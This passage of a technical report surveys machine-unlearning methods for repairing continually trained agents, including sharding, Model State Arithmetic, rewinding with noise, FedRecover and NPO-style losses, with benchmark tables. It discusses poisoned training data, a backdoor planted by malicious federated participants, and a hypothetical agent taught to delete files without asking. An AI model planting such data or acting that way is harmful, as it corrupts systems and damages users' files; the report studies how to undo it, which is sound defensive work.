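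However, each month's adapter would start from the base model and learn nothing from earlier months. Older adapters could also outvote newer ones. If a software library changed its commands in October, then by the end of the year nine monthly adapters would have learned the old commands and only three the new ones. The operator could give recent adapters more weight, but this would make the agent depend on less data.

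Dividing a shard into dated slices lets later training build on earlier training, but removing old data still requires repeating the shard's later training. Slicing can also cause forgetting if each stage trains only on the newest slice. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (Mahi, Ferdous and colleagues, 2026) reports this in image classifiers whose slices contained different kinds of objects. Mixing in 20% of the data from earlier slices gave an accuracy of 69.7%, and 40% raised it to 73.9%. SISA itself trains on all the earlier data as well as the new slice at every stage. With twelve monthly slices and one pass per stage, this means processing 78 months of data instead of 12.

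#### Contamination between shards

Contamination can spread between shards with separate weights if all the shards help produce the agent's actions and those actions affect new training records. Suppose ten shards each have one weight, the agent uses their average, and a bad record leaves one weight off by 4. The agent is then off by 0.4. If each new record takes on half of the agent's error, as in the earlier example, every shard receives new records that are off by 0.2. Retraining the original shard without the bad record does not remove this error from the other nine.

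Voting could reduce the spread, because nine sound shards would often outvote the bad one. A more reliable solution is to have each source's adapter handle only that source's tasks and learn only from them, which keeps both the weights and the data separate. But each new source's adapter would start from the base model, and the agent would have to learn the same lesson separately for each source.

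#### Why S3T's orderings do not suit a stream

S3T's cyclic orderings require every slice in advance. The copy trained in the order 4, 1, 2, 3 cannot begin until slice 4 exists, but an agent's experience arrives in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. The operator could train and deploy the first copy as the data arrives, then train the others once all four slices are complete. Until then, a bad record in slice 1 would disable the whole shard. A fifth slice would need its own layers and a new copy that starts with it.

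Bad data may also still influence the reordered copies indirectly. Suppose slice 1 is bad and the operator switches to the copy trained on slices 2, 3 and 4 but not slice 1. An agent that had already learned from slice 1 may have produced the trajectories in those three slices. The forget set would then have to include those trajectories too, which could leave the operator with no usable slice.

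## Using an old checkpoint to correct the current model

An operator has to set up shards before the bad data arrives, and a replay repeats nearly all the training that came after that data. Many operators have no shards and too much later training to repeat, but still have an old checkpoint. They can train a copy of it on the bad data, measure how the copy's weights change, and subtract that change from the current model's weights instead of rolling back.

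### Model State Arithmetic

*Revisiting the Past* introduces this method as Model State Arithmetic (MSA). It has three steps:

1. The operator takes a checkpoint from before the bad data, with weights $\theta_0$, and fine-tunes a copy of it on the forget set alone. The copy ends at weights $\theta_1$.
2. The difference, $\vec\theta_f = \theta_1 - \theta_0$, is the forget vector. It estimates what the bad data did to the weights.
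3. The operator subtracts a multiple of the forget vector from the current weights $\theta_D$:

$$\theta_{\text{unlearn}} = \theta_D - \alpha\,\vec\theta_f.$$

An operator who also has good data can fine-tune another copy of the checkpoint on a sample of the retain set, usually as large as the forget set. This gives a retain vector, $\vec\theta_r = \theta_2 - \theta_0$, which the operator adds back:

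$$\theta_{\text{unlearn}} = \theta_D - \alpha\,\vec\theta_f + \beta\,\vec\theta_r.$$

The operator tries several values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and keeps the ones that score best on a set of test questions. Each trial requires some arithmetic and a test run but no further training, so the amount of training depends on the size of the forget set and not on how much the model has learned since the old checkpoint. MSA needs no training log and no optimizer state from that checkpoint. But it repairs only the weights, so if the operator carries Adam's running averages into the next update, they still come from the contaminated run.

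In the first section's toy example, the weight started at 0, trained on 8 (the bad record), 2 and 4, and ended at 3.5 instead of 2.5. Fine-tuning the checkpoint at 0 on the bad record moves it to 4, so the forget vector is +4. Subtracting it with $\alpha = 1$ gives −0.5, the same overshoot as before, while $\alpha = 0.25$ gives exactly 2.5. If the operator also trains a copy of the checkpoint on the good record 4, the retain vector is +2, and $\alpha = 0.75$ with $\beta = 1$ gives 2.5 as well.

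A real model has billions of weights, and MSA uses the same $\alpha$ for all of them. Suppose the toy model has a second weight. The bad record moves it from 0 to 4, and the good records don't change it. The forget vector is 4 for both weights, but the remaining errors are 1 and 4. An $\alpha$ of 0.25 repairs only the first weight, and an $\alpha$ of 1 repairs only the second. The best compromise, 0.625, leaves each weight off by 1.5, in opposite directions. MSA should therefore work best when later training has removed about the same fraction of the bad data's effect from every weight, or hardly any of it.

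Unlike replay, tuning $\alpha$ on the model's behavior can also correct for later records that the bad record contaminated. When the agent in the toy example generated its own later records, the contaminated weight ended at 4.75, and replaying the log without the bad record still left it at 3.75. MSA with $\alpha = 0.5625$ reaches 2.5, because the contaminated later records had pushed the weight in the same direction as the bad one. In a large model this would hold only in part, and the operator would need tests for correct behavior.

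### Does the earlier knowledge come back?

If false records have taught an agent the wrong arguments for a tool, the agent should go back to using the right ones, not just forget what the records taught it. Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024), in *RESTOR*, built a test of this recovery. They collected 1,051 facts about 50 famous people and had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages containing false versions, such as that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. They trained a model on the passages, applied an unlearning method, and asked the model about the original facts again.

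Llama 3 8B answered 65.8% of the questions correctly before this training. Training on passages containing only false facts lowered its accuracy to 61.5%. When each passage also contained five true facts about unrelated subjects, accuracy fell to 44.5%. Rezaei and colleagues had not expected the true facts to make the damage worse. The result suggests that a bad trajectory can do serious harm even if much of it is sound.

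They then tried three methods that adjust only the current model, and looked at the questions that the model had answered correctly before training on the false passages but not after. Gradient ascent restored the right answer to 21% of these questions and produced a new wrong answer to 66%. Negative preference optimization (NPO), which lowers the probability of the forget set more gently, restored 73%. NPO did not train the model on the correct facts, so the model must still have stored them. Correct answers were most likely to return for properties that the model had learned well, such as a person's citizenship. They mostly did not return for causes of death and awards.

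No method repaired a more diffuse kind of damage. Rezaei and colleagues replaced common names in Wikipedia passages, such as "John", with the names of five of the famous people. Accuracy on those five fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and the best of the three methods raised it only to 32.4%.

*Revisiting the Past*, which has the same lead author, ran the standard RESTOR test on MSA. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

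| Model | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the false facts | 64.8 | 49.8 |
| After the false facts | 44.3 | 37.6 |
| MSA, checkpoint just before the false facts | 64.0 | 47.8 |
| MSA, oldest checkpoint tested | 59.4 | 45.7 |
| SatImp | 49.2 | 40.3 |
| NPO | 48.5 | 34.7 |
| Task vector | 44.5 | 38.5 |
| RMU | 41.5 | 36.0 |
| GradDiff | 26.1 | 21.3 |

With the nearest checkpoint, MSA recovered 96% of the lost accuracy in Llama and 84% in OLMo. The other methods, which use only the current model, recovered at most about a quarter. MSA used no retain vector, while the others also trained on general web text to protect the model's abilities.

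The task vector method is the most informative comparison with MSA because it also fine-tunes on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change in weights. The only important difference is that it starts from the current model, which has already learned the false facts. It recovered almost nothing in either model, so MSA's advantage comes from the old checkpoint.

NPO did much worse here than in the original RESTOR experiments, where it brought accuracy back to 63.9%. Those experiments used LoRA both to plant the false facts and to run NPO. *Revisiting the Past* used instruction-tuned Llama and tried NPO with one learning rate and one weighting, varying only how long it ran. Better tuning might narrow MSA's lead, especially for an agent that learns through an adapter.

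Plain rollback would have beaten every method in the table, because the models learned the false facts last and the checkpoint from just before them is the clean reference model. RESTOR shows that MSA can undo false facts, but not that it has any advantage over rollback.

### Why not just use the old checkpoint?

*Revisiting the Past* raises this objection itself and replies that a model gains much knowledge and ability after any given checkpoint, which unlearning should keep. Two other tests, TOFU and MUSE-Books, measure whether unlearning does this, because in them the model learns good and unwanted data together, so rollback would lose both.

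In the TOFU test, OLMo 2 7B learned facts about 200 invented authors and then had to forget 20 of them. GPT-4o judged which of several candidate answers each response most resembled. In the table, "forgotten" is the share of questions about the 20 authors where the response no longer resembled the true answer. "Same as clean" is the share of those questions where the response most resembled the clean reference model's answer. "Retained" is the share of questions about the other authors that the model still answered acceptably.

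| Model | Forgotten | Same as clean | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| MSA, checkpoint just before TOFU | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| MSA, about 100 billion tokens earlier | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| MSA, about 3.5 trillion tokens earlier | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| NPO | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| RMU | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| Task vector | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.82 |

Three more methods made the model forget less than half of the answers. RMU had the best scores for forgetting and retention, but it often made the model refuse to answer questions about the forgotten authors, which would not repair an agent.

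MSA came closest to the clean model's answers, though it matched fewer than half of them. The clean model was never trained on the 20 authors and can only guess, so a low match is less worrying here than on questions with a right answer. The loss of good knowledge is a bigger concern. The University of Maryland's *UMD Team Develops Precise ‘Undo Button’ for AI Memory* describes MSA as "surgically precise", but the retained score fell from 0.94 to 0.82 on this test. Rollback would have brought that score close to zero.

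*Revisiting the Past* also tuned MSA and competing methods on TOFU in a way that makes the results somewhat optimistic. It chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ using a score that includes how closely the answers match the clean model's, but an operator who had the clean model would not need MSA. On RESTOR, it tuned on a tenth of the questions, with their correct answers. An agent's operator could do something similar with tasks whose correct outcome is known.

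For MUSE-Books, OLMo was trained on 29 books, four of which then had to be unlearned. MSA reduced the model's score for reproducing text from those four from 0.49 to 0.16, compared with 0.17 for the clean model. On questions about the remaining books, the model scored 0.65 after MSA, compared with 0.62 before the repair and 0.67 for the clean model. NPO and RMU did about as well on those questions (0.62 and 0.64), but GradDiff, which combines a form of gradient ascent with training on the retain set, fell to 0.45. MSA also did well on tests of whether an attacker could tell that the four books had been in the training data, while NPO failed completely. These tests matter mainly for privacy.

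MUSE-Books is an easy case in one respect, because the four forgotten books contained more text than the other 25 together, so the retain vector came from training on all of the good data. An agent's operator who removes a few hundred bad trajectories could realistically retrain on only a small fraction of the good ones.

### How old can the checkpoint be?

The OLMo model had trained on about 4 trillion tokens before these tests, and its developers had published checkpoints from throughout that training. On RESTOR, using a checkpoint from 500 billion tokens brought accuracy back to 45.7%, one from 2.2 trillion to 46.2%, and one from just before the false facts were introduced to 47.8%. Later checkpoints worked better, but the earliest still recovered two thirds of the lost accuracy. *Revisiting the Past* suggests that false facts change the weights in a distinctive way that can be detected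 even with an early checkpoint.

The checkpoint's age mattered more where the model had good knowledge that it could lose. On TOFU, checkpoints up to about 300 billion tokens old worked as well as the newest one, but the oldest cut retention to 0.64. On MUSE-Books, the two oldest checkpoints lowered the score for the remaining books to 0.51 and 0.45.

An operator who does not know when the bad data entered can still use MSA, which needs only a checkpoint that is certainly earlier. Most agents begin as a released model, so even an operator who saved nothing during months of fine-tuning can usually get the original weights. An operator using an adapter already has them. The RESTOR result for Llama's oldest checkpoint, 59.4%, came from a version released before the model learned to follow instructions.

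Not going back far enough causes a different problem, which is that the forget vector is too small. If the toy operator uses the checkpoint at weight 4, which has already trained on the bad record, fine-tuning on that record again moves the weight only to 6, so the forget vector is +2 instead of +4. A checkpoint that had learned the record perfectly would stay at 8, leaving nothing to subtract.

*Revisiting the Past* tested this with a smaller Llama model trained on TOFU, then about 20 million tokens of web text, then TOFU again. Before the repair, the model had forgotten only 4% of the answers about the 20 authors.

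| Checkpoint used for MSA | Forgotten | Same as clean | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any TOFU training | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| After the first TOFU training | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| After the web text | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| The final model | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.81 |

The contaminated checkpoints worked less well, but they still removed much of the unwanted knowledge. Rolling back to any of them would have restored a model trained on the forget set. MSA is therefore less sensitive than rollback to a wrong estimate of when the contamination began, although an operator who suspects that it began early should choose an older checkpoint.

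In a related test, the small model trained on TOFU once and then on the web text. The web text alone raised its forgotten score from 0.05 to 0.48 and lowered its retained score from 0.98 to 0.66. MSA with a clean checkpoint then raised the forgotten score to 0.83, the same as the clean model's, and slightly raised the retained score. Of these experiments, this one is the most similar to the case of an agent that has kept learning after the bad data, but the later text was unrelated to TOFU and the model did not write it.

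Two newer methods try to find the direction in which to correct the weights without fine-tuning a separate model on the bad data. *Unmerge* (2026) takes the total change since the starting weights and learns to split it into a part due to the forget set and a remainder. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) describes MSA as the closest method to its own, SHIFT, which shrinks the weights, trains on the retain set to restore the model, and extrapolates from the result. SHIFT uses a property that the clean model should have to calculate how far to extrapolate, whereas MSA relies on a tuned $\alpha$.

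### A guarantee from rewinding and adding noise

MSA offers no bound on how much of the bad data's influence remains, even when it scores well. *Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) proves such a bound for a method that repeats only the last part of training. The operator loads the checkpoint from $K$ steps before the end of the original run, trains for $K$ steps on the retain set alone, and adds random noise to every weight.

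Unlike a replay, this method usually starts from a checkpoint already trained on the forget set. In Mu and Klabjan's analysis, every training step uses the whole dataset, so only the starting weights are free of the forget set's influence. The noise has to hide whatever influence remains after the last $K$ steps.

The guarantee compares the repaired model $X$ with a model $Y$ that the operator would get by retraining from scratch without the forget set and adding the same kind of noise. For every set $S$ of possible weights,

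$$P[X \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,P[Y \in S] + \delta,$$

and the same holds with $X$ and $Y$ exchanged. With small $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, nobody could reliably tell from the weights which procedure produced them. If the forget set holds $m$ of the $n$ training records, the noise needs a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \frac{2mG\,h(K)\sqrt{2\log(1.25/\delta)}}{Ln\epsilon}, \qquad h(K) = \left[\left(1+\frac{\eta L n}{n-m}\right)^{T-K} - 1\right](1+\eta L)^K.$$

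$\eta$ is the learning rate, $G$ is the largest possible gradient for a single record, and $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change as the weights move. The noise shrinks when the forget set is a smaller share of the data and vanishes at $K = T$, when the method becomes full retraining.

Under this formula, a short rewind may reduce the noise very little. For a run of 1,000 steps with $\eta L = 0.01$ and a forget set that is a tiny fraction of the data, $h(K)$ is close to $1.01^{1000} - 1.01^K$. Repeating the last half of training then reduces the noise by less than 1%, and repeating 90% reduces it by about 37%. To cut it by 90%, the operator has to repeat 99% of the run. The proof allows for the worst case, in which every step amplifies the difference between two models, and real training usually amplifies it less.

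The proof also assumes plain gradient descent on the full dataset, a small learning rate and known limits $G$ and $L$. It therefore does not cover language models, which are trained with Adam on small batches. Mu and Klabjan's experiments used large batches and estimated the two limits by sampling.

In the larger experiment, an image classifier learned to label photos of 100 celebrities as male or female and then had to forget a few of the celebrities. The measure is AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. All the rewound models had noise with a standard deviation of 0.01.

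| Model | Forgotten people | New test photos |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.999 | 0.984 |
| Rewound 7–10% | 0.924 | 0.948 |
| Rewound 74% | 0.900 | 0.953 |
| Retrained in full, no noise | 0.946 | 0.984 |

Because Mu and Klabjan are concerned with privacy, they count the low scores on the forgotten people as a success. For an operator correcting an agent, a score below that of the fully retrained model means damage. The noise also lowered the score on new photos by about three points, even after the operator had repeated three quarters of the training.

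An agent's history offers a better option than the one in the proof, because bad records usually arrive partway through training. If the chosen checkpoint is older than the first bad record, the operator doesn't need to add noise, and training on the retained data from there is ordinary replay. Noise is useful only when no clean checkpoint exists or starting from one is impractical. The amount needed would then depend on how far the contamination had spread, which the operator has no good way to calculate.

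Mu and Klabjan also describe how to compute a missing checkpoint by running gradient descent backwards. A forward step gives $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\nabla f(\theta_t)$, and if $\eta$ is below $1/L$, an operator who knows $\theta_{t+1}$ can solve this for $\theta_t$. In the toy example, the earlier weight is twice the later one minus the record. Starting from a weight of 3.5, undoing records 4, 2 and 8 in that order gives weights of 3, 4 and 0.

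Every step back also doubles any error in the weight. If the final value is off by 0.01, the reconstructed value would be off by 0.08 after three steps back and by more than 10,000 after 20. A smaller learning rate slows this growth, but the operator still needs the original data and has to solve a small optimization problem for each step. The method might recover a checkpoint from a few steps ago, but it does not replace a saved copy for an agent with months of updates.

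### Estimating the clean gradients

A replay takes a lot of compute, mainly because it recomputes the gradients of good records. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) avoids most of this work by correcting the old gradients instead. The method was designed for federated learning, in which many participants, such as phones, train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a central server sends out the current weights, every participant returns a gradient computed on its own data, and the server combines the gradients to update the weights.

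Some participants may be malicious, and the server often discovers this only after they have sent many false gradients. It could discard them and train again with the rest, but then every honest phone would have to repeat its work. FedRecover has the server store the weights and all the gradients from the original training. After removing the malicious participants, it restarts from the initial weights and estimates what each honest participant would now send:

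$$\hat g = \bar g + H(\hat w - \bar w).$$

Here $\bar g$ is the stored gradient, $\bar w$ the weights at which the participant computed it, $\hat w$ the weights in the repaired run, and $H$ the curvature of that participant's loss. The second term accounts for the gradient's dependence on the weights, which made simple subtraction fail in the toy example. In the original run, which included the bad record, record 2 had a gradient of +2 at weight 4. In the repaired run the weight is 0 and the curvature is 1, so the estimate is $2 + (0-4) = -2$, which is correct. For record 4, the estimate is $-1 + (1-3) = -3$, also correct. The weight ends at 2.5, and the operator doesn't have to look at either record again.

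In a neural network, the server can only approximate $H$. FedRecover uses L-BFGS, which infers the curvature from a few recent pairs of weights and exact gradients. To obtain these gradients and stop errors from building up, the server requests them from the honest participants in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that, and in the last five. It also requests them whenever an estimate is abnormally large.

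Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover on small networks with up to 100 participants. In one test on images of handwritten digits, 40 malicious participants had planted a backdoor that worked every time. FedRecover and full retraining both reduced its success rate to 1%, with the same 7% error on ordinary images, but FedRecover saved the participants 88% of the work of retraining. Almost all of that saving comes from the schedule of exact rounds, which requires real gradients in about 222 of 2,000 rounds. Reusing the stored gradients without the curvature correction produced a model little better than guessing.

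The server has to know which participants were malicious, but not when they started. Cao and colleagues restart from the initial weights, which contain nobody's data, because the server cannot tell which later checkpoint is clean. The remaining risk is a missed attacker, whose stored gradients go back into the repaired model and who can attack again in the exact rounds. Against an attack meant to raise the error rate, FedRecover stayed about as accurate as full retraining even when half the attackers escaped detection, provided the server combined gradients by a median or trimmed average. With ordinary averaging, it was less accurate than full retraining once 40% escaped.

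Cao and colleagues prove that the repaired model stays close to the retrained one if the loss has a single lowest point, all attackers have been found and the estimation error is limited. They acknowledge that neural networks may not meet these conditions.

Storage is the main obstacle to using FedRecover for a large agent. The tests needed up to 200 GB, and Cao and colleagues estimate about 100 TB for a small image model with a million participants, each taking part in 100 rounds. An operator could treat ten customers as the participants and store a separate gradient for each at every training step. For an agent with 7 billion weights, at two bytes per number, 1,000 steps would take about 154 TB, including a copy of the weights at each step. With an adapter of 40 million weights, the same history would take about 0.9 TB.

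The savings might also be smaller for such an operator. FedRecover reduces computation on participants' phones by adding computation on the server, and an operator who trains an agent in one data center has to supply the compute for both. As with replay, the repaired model would still learn from trajectories that the contaminated agent produced.

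## Approximate unlearning on models trained in stages

The methods in the last section all need either an old checkpoint or stored gradients. An operator who kept neither still has the current weights and usually the bad records. The simplest unlearning methods for language models need only these, because they train the current model a little further so that it assigns the bad records lower probability. *Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) still uses such methods as the base for a newer one.

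### Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO

Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. For an agent, $x$ is everything it has seen so far in the task and $y$ is its next action. Ordinary training raises the logarithm of this probability. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) proposed simply reversing the sign. The resulting method, gradient ascent, minimizes the average log probability over the forget set $D_f$:

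$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

The gradient ascent loss has no minimum, because the logarithm of the unwanted answer's probability keeps falling as that probability approaches zero. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (*Negative Preference Optimization*, 2024) show that a step can still move the model by a constant amount after it has stopped giving the unwanted answer. When they had a model forget 1% of the invented authors in TOFU, gradient ascent came closest to the retrained model at the sixth step, then quickly got worse, and with longer training the model wrote gibberish.

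Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), slows down as it succeeds. They derived it from a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, by keeping only the rejected ones. The loss compares the current probability with that of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it was before unlearning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

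The gradient for each record is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^\beta}{\pi_\theta^\beta+\pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta}.$$

At the start the two models are identical, so $W$ is 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, it falls to 0.5 when the record's probability is 1/9 of its original value, and to 0.2 when it is 1/81. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simple classifier, the weights' distance from their starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

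Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, object to the reference model. Because $W$ starts at 1 for every record, NPO's first steps are the same as gradient ascent's. NPO also keeps lowering the probability of records that the model hardly knew, at the expense of those it had memorized. Their version, SimNPO, drops the reference model and divides by the answer's length $|y|$ in tokens:

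$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)-\gamma\right)\right].$$

Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, and $\gamma$ is an optional margin, usually zero. Fan and colleagues found short answers harder to unlearn with NPO, so the division gives them more weight. An agent's trajectories can vary in length far more than TOFU's answers, so this weighting could strongly affect the agent's repair.

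The next table shows their results for unlearning 5% of TOFU from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the model with a retrained one on the forget set, and a value near 1 means the test found no difference. Model utility combines scores on the retained authors, real authors and general facts. GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO also trained on retained data here.

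| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Probability of retained answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

SimNPO matches the retrained model almost perfectly on the forget set, but the probability of the retained answers falls from 0.99 to 0.56. An operator who checked only the forgotten records would miss this damage.

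These methods are attractive because they need few resources. If they don't use the retained data, one pass takes about as much compute as ordinary training on the forget set, however long the agent has been learning. The operator needs no training log, optimizer state or old checkpoint. Even NPO's reference model is a copy of the current weights.

### Why the order of training matters

Princeton Language and Intelligence's *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, published in October 2025, argues that when a model has trained in stages, the right correction depends on the order of the stages. A method that uses only gradients computed on the forget set, which the paper calls local, cannot reliably produce the clean reference model without information about that order.

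The theorem concerns linear regression. Each training stage fits a dataset $(X, y)$ but penalizes movement away from the previous weights:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \arg\min_\theta\; \|X\theta-y\|^2+\mu\|\theta-\theta_{\text{old}}\|^2.$$

One model trains on dataset $A$ and then on $B$. The other trains on $B$ and then on $A$, and generally ends at different weights. The operator now runs gradient ascent on both models, with the same forget set of $k$ records $(X_U, y_U)$ and the same learning rate $\eta$. One step gives

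$$\theta_t = (I+M)\,\theta_{t-1}-\frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^\top y_U, \qquad M = \frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^\top X_U.$$

The last term is the same for both models, so subtracting one model's equation from the other's leaves only the difference between their weights, $\Delta_t$:

$$\Delta_t = (I+M)\,\Delta_{t-1}.$$

Multiplying by $I+M$ stretches the difference in every direction that the forget records span and leaves it unchanged in the others. If the data comes from continuous distributions, the two models differ in at least one of the stretched directions with probability 1. Their weights therefore move apart exponentially, and so do their predictions on any test set sensitive to those directions. If two models are a distance $d$ apart, at least one of them must be $d/2$ or farther from the same clean reference, so the method must fail for at least one of them.

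The report's toy model shows this with a single weight. Its usual update moves the weight halfway to the record, which is the formula for one training stage with $\mu = 1$. Suppose one agent trains on the bad record 8 and then the good record 2, while the other trains on them in the opposite order. The clean weight is 1 in both cases, because only the good record remains. The operator runs gradient ascent on the 8 with $\eta = 0.2$, so $M$ is 0.4 and each step multiplies the difference by 1.4.

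| Ascent steps | Bad record first | Bad record last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | −1.8 | 1.14 | 2.94 |
| 3 | −5.72 | −1.60 | 4.12 |

One step repairs the first agent exactly but leaves the second at 3.1. Two steps nearly repair the second but push the first well past the clean weight. The bad record alone doesn't show how many steps to take.

An operator who knew the order, or who tested each agent's behavior after every step, could stop at a different point for each agent. The theorem does not rule this out, and an agent's operator usually knows when a record entered training. With many weights, however, this may not be enough. In the linear model, gradient ascent moves the weights only in the directions that the forget records span. All of the forget set's effect lies in those directions if it was the last stage, but any later stages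 will usually have turned part of the effect into directions that gradient ascent cannot reach in any number of steps.

The proof covers only gradient ascent on a linear model. For NPO, SimNPO and real language models, the evidence is experimental.

### The same four stages in four orders

The Princeton researchers fine-tuned three Llama base models, with about 1, 8 and 13 billion weights, and two Qwen base models, with 1.5 and 14 billion. They used LoRA adapters and the same four datasets for all five.

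| Stage | Examples | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 4,000 | 10 |
| Facts about TOFU's invented authors | 4,000 | 4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 8,000 | 2 |
| Refusing unsafe requests | 4,500 | 2 |

The refusals were the forget set. The researchers placed them first, second, third or last and kept the other three stages in the order shown. This gave 20 fine-tuned models. They then applied gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO separately to each, which gave 60 unlearned models.

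The design suits the question because removing the refusals always leaves the same three stages in the same order. The four versions of each model therefore share one clean reference, apart from random variation in training. If they behave differently after the same unlearning procedure, they cannot all match that reference.

Models trained in different orders did behave differently during unlearning, often within the first few steps. The accuracy lost on GSM8K varied by more than 20% between orders. Using a lower learning rate for the two largest models did not prevent large differences. Before unlearning, some versions of the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models nearly matched each other in the probabilities they gave to the refusals and to the retained answers, but they still diverged. An operator therefore can't predict the side effects just by checking how well the agent currently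 remembers the bad records.

The largest runs were too expensive to repeat with several random seeds. The researchers repeated the small Qwen model's runs with four seeds, and the results agreed closely for the first few steps but then diverged. Differences between orders also remained when they tried other learning rates and another learning-rate schedule on small models.

#### Suppressing one wording or the whole behavior

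In a separate experiment, the researchers tested whether unlearning one answer also suppresses others with the same meaning. They trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model on 40 unsafe requests, each with a refusal and two differently worded harmful answers. They tried all six orders of the three kinds of answer, then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of the harmful wordings.

In four of the six orders, only that wording became less likely. In the other two, the only ones in which the model had learned that wording first, both harmful wordings became less likely than the refusal. One small experiment can't establish a general rule, but it shows a risk for agents. If bad trajectories taught an agent to delete files without asking, unlearning might suppress the exact command in the records and leave an equivalent command as likely as before.

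### Recent data was the slowest to unlearn

The Princeton researchers also found that models usually forgot the refusals most slowly when they had learned them last, a pattern the researchers call a recency effect. The forget score measures how far the average log probability fell for the standard refusal and 20 similar phrases. After gradient ascent on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the score was 7.9 when the refusals had come first and only 0.18 when they had come last. A drop of 7.9 in the natural logarithm divides a probability by about 2,700, and a drop of 0.18 lowers it by about 16%.

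The effect appeared in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and method. The exception was SimNPO on the small Qwen model, where the version that learned the refusals last was not the slowest, though its forget score was still below average. The SimNPO loss in this study leaves out the division by answer length, so the SimNPO results may not apply to Fan and colleagues' version. In tests with other learning rates, the effect held at every rate for the small Qwen model but only at high rates for a Llama model.

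Models that forgot slowly often lost less of their other abilities, as one would expect if they had changed less overall. This pattern did not hold for the small Qwen model at a higher learning rate, where the version that had learned the refusals last was still the slowest to forget but lost the most of its other abilities.

The cause is uncertain. The researchers suggest that the model fits the last stage's data especially well, partly because the learning rate usually falls near the end of training. The toy model behaves this way, since the weight that has just trained on the 8 is closer to it and has a smaller gradient. A language model that is almost certain of an answer also has a small gradient for it. But these experiments used AdamW, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so small gradients alone should not slow unlearning much. Some models also diverged despite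 nearly equal starting probabilities, which suggests that this explanation is incomplete.

Research on memorization offers mixed evidence for the researchers' suggestion. Fan and colleagues found that NPO had more trouble with strongly memorized answers, which fits the suggestion, but *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) finds that stronger memorization can make forgetting easier. It argues that unlearning succeeds when the updates become unstable enough to push the model out of the solution it reached in training.

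Other researchers who cite the Princeton result have mostly studied related questions. For example, *When Is Deletion Ordering Tractable?* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from one fixed trained model and varies the order of the deletions instead of the order of training. The evidence for the recency effect in language models therefore seems to come from one group's experiments.

### What the theorem leaves out

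According to a theorem from Princeton researchers, an unlearning method for a model trained in stages can have at most two of three properties: using only the forget set, working without knowledge of the training order, and matching the clean reference model. The theorem does not cover replay, sharding or using an old checkpoint, because these rely on material from earlier in training. It also does not cover methods that use retained data.

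#### Adding retained data

GradDiff minimizes the loss on the retain set minus $\rho$ times the loss on the forget set. In the toy model, with the good record 2 and the bad record 8, training to the lowest point of this combined loss gives

$$w = \frac{2-8\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

The starting weight doesn't appear in this formula, so both agents end at the same weight regardless of training order. That weight is wrong, because training to the lowest point on the good record alone would give 2, while GradDiff gives 1.33 with $\rho = 0.1$ and 0 with $\rho = 0.25$. When $\rho$ is 1 or more, GradDiff's objective has no lowest point.

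*Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) derives this gap for linear regression with any number of weights. The gap disappears when $\rho$ is zero, which amounts to ordinary training on the retained data, or when the clean model fits the forget set perfectly. The formula also shows how much a change aimed at the bad records affects the model's other outputs. In the linear case, an operator can calculate this effect before attempting a repair, without retraining.

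They also adjusted several methods on a small image classifier until each had the same loss on the forget set as a retrained model. The resulting classifiers still gave very different outputs from one another, and all of them could differ substantially from the retrained model. Matching the retrained model's loss is therefore a poor criterion for when to stop unlearning.

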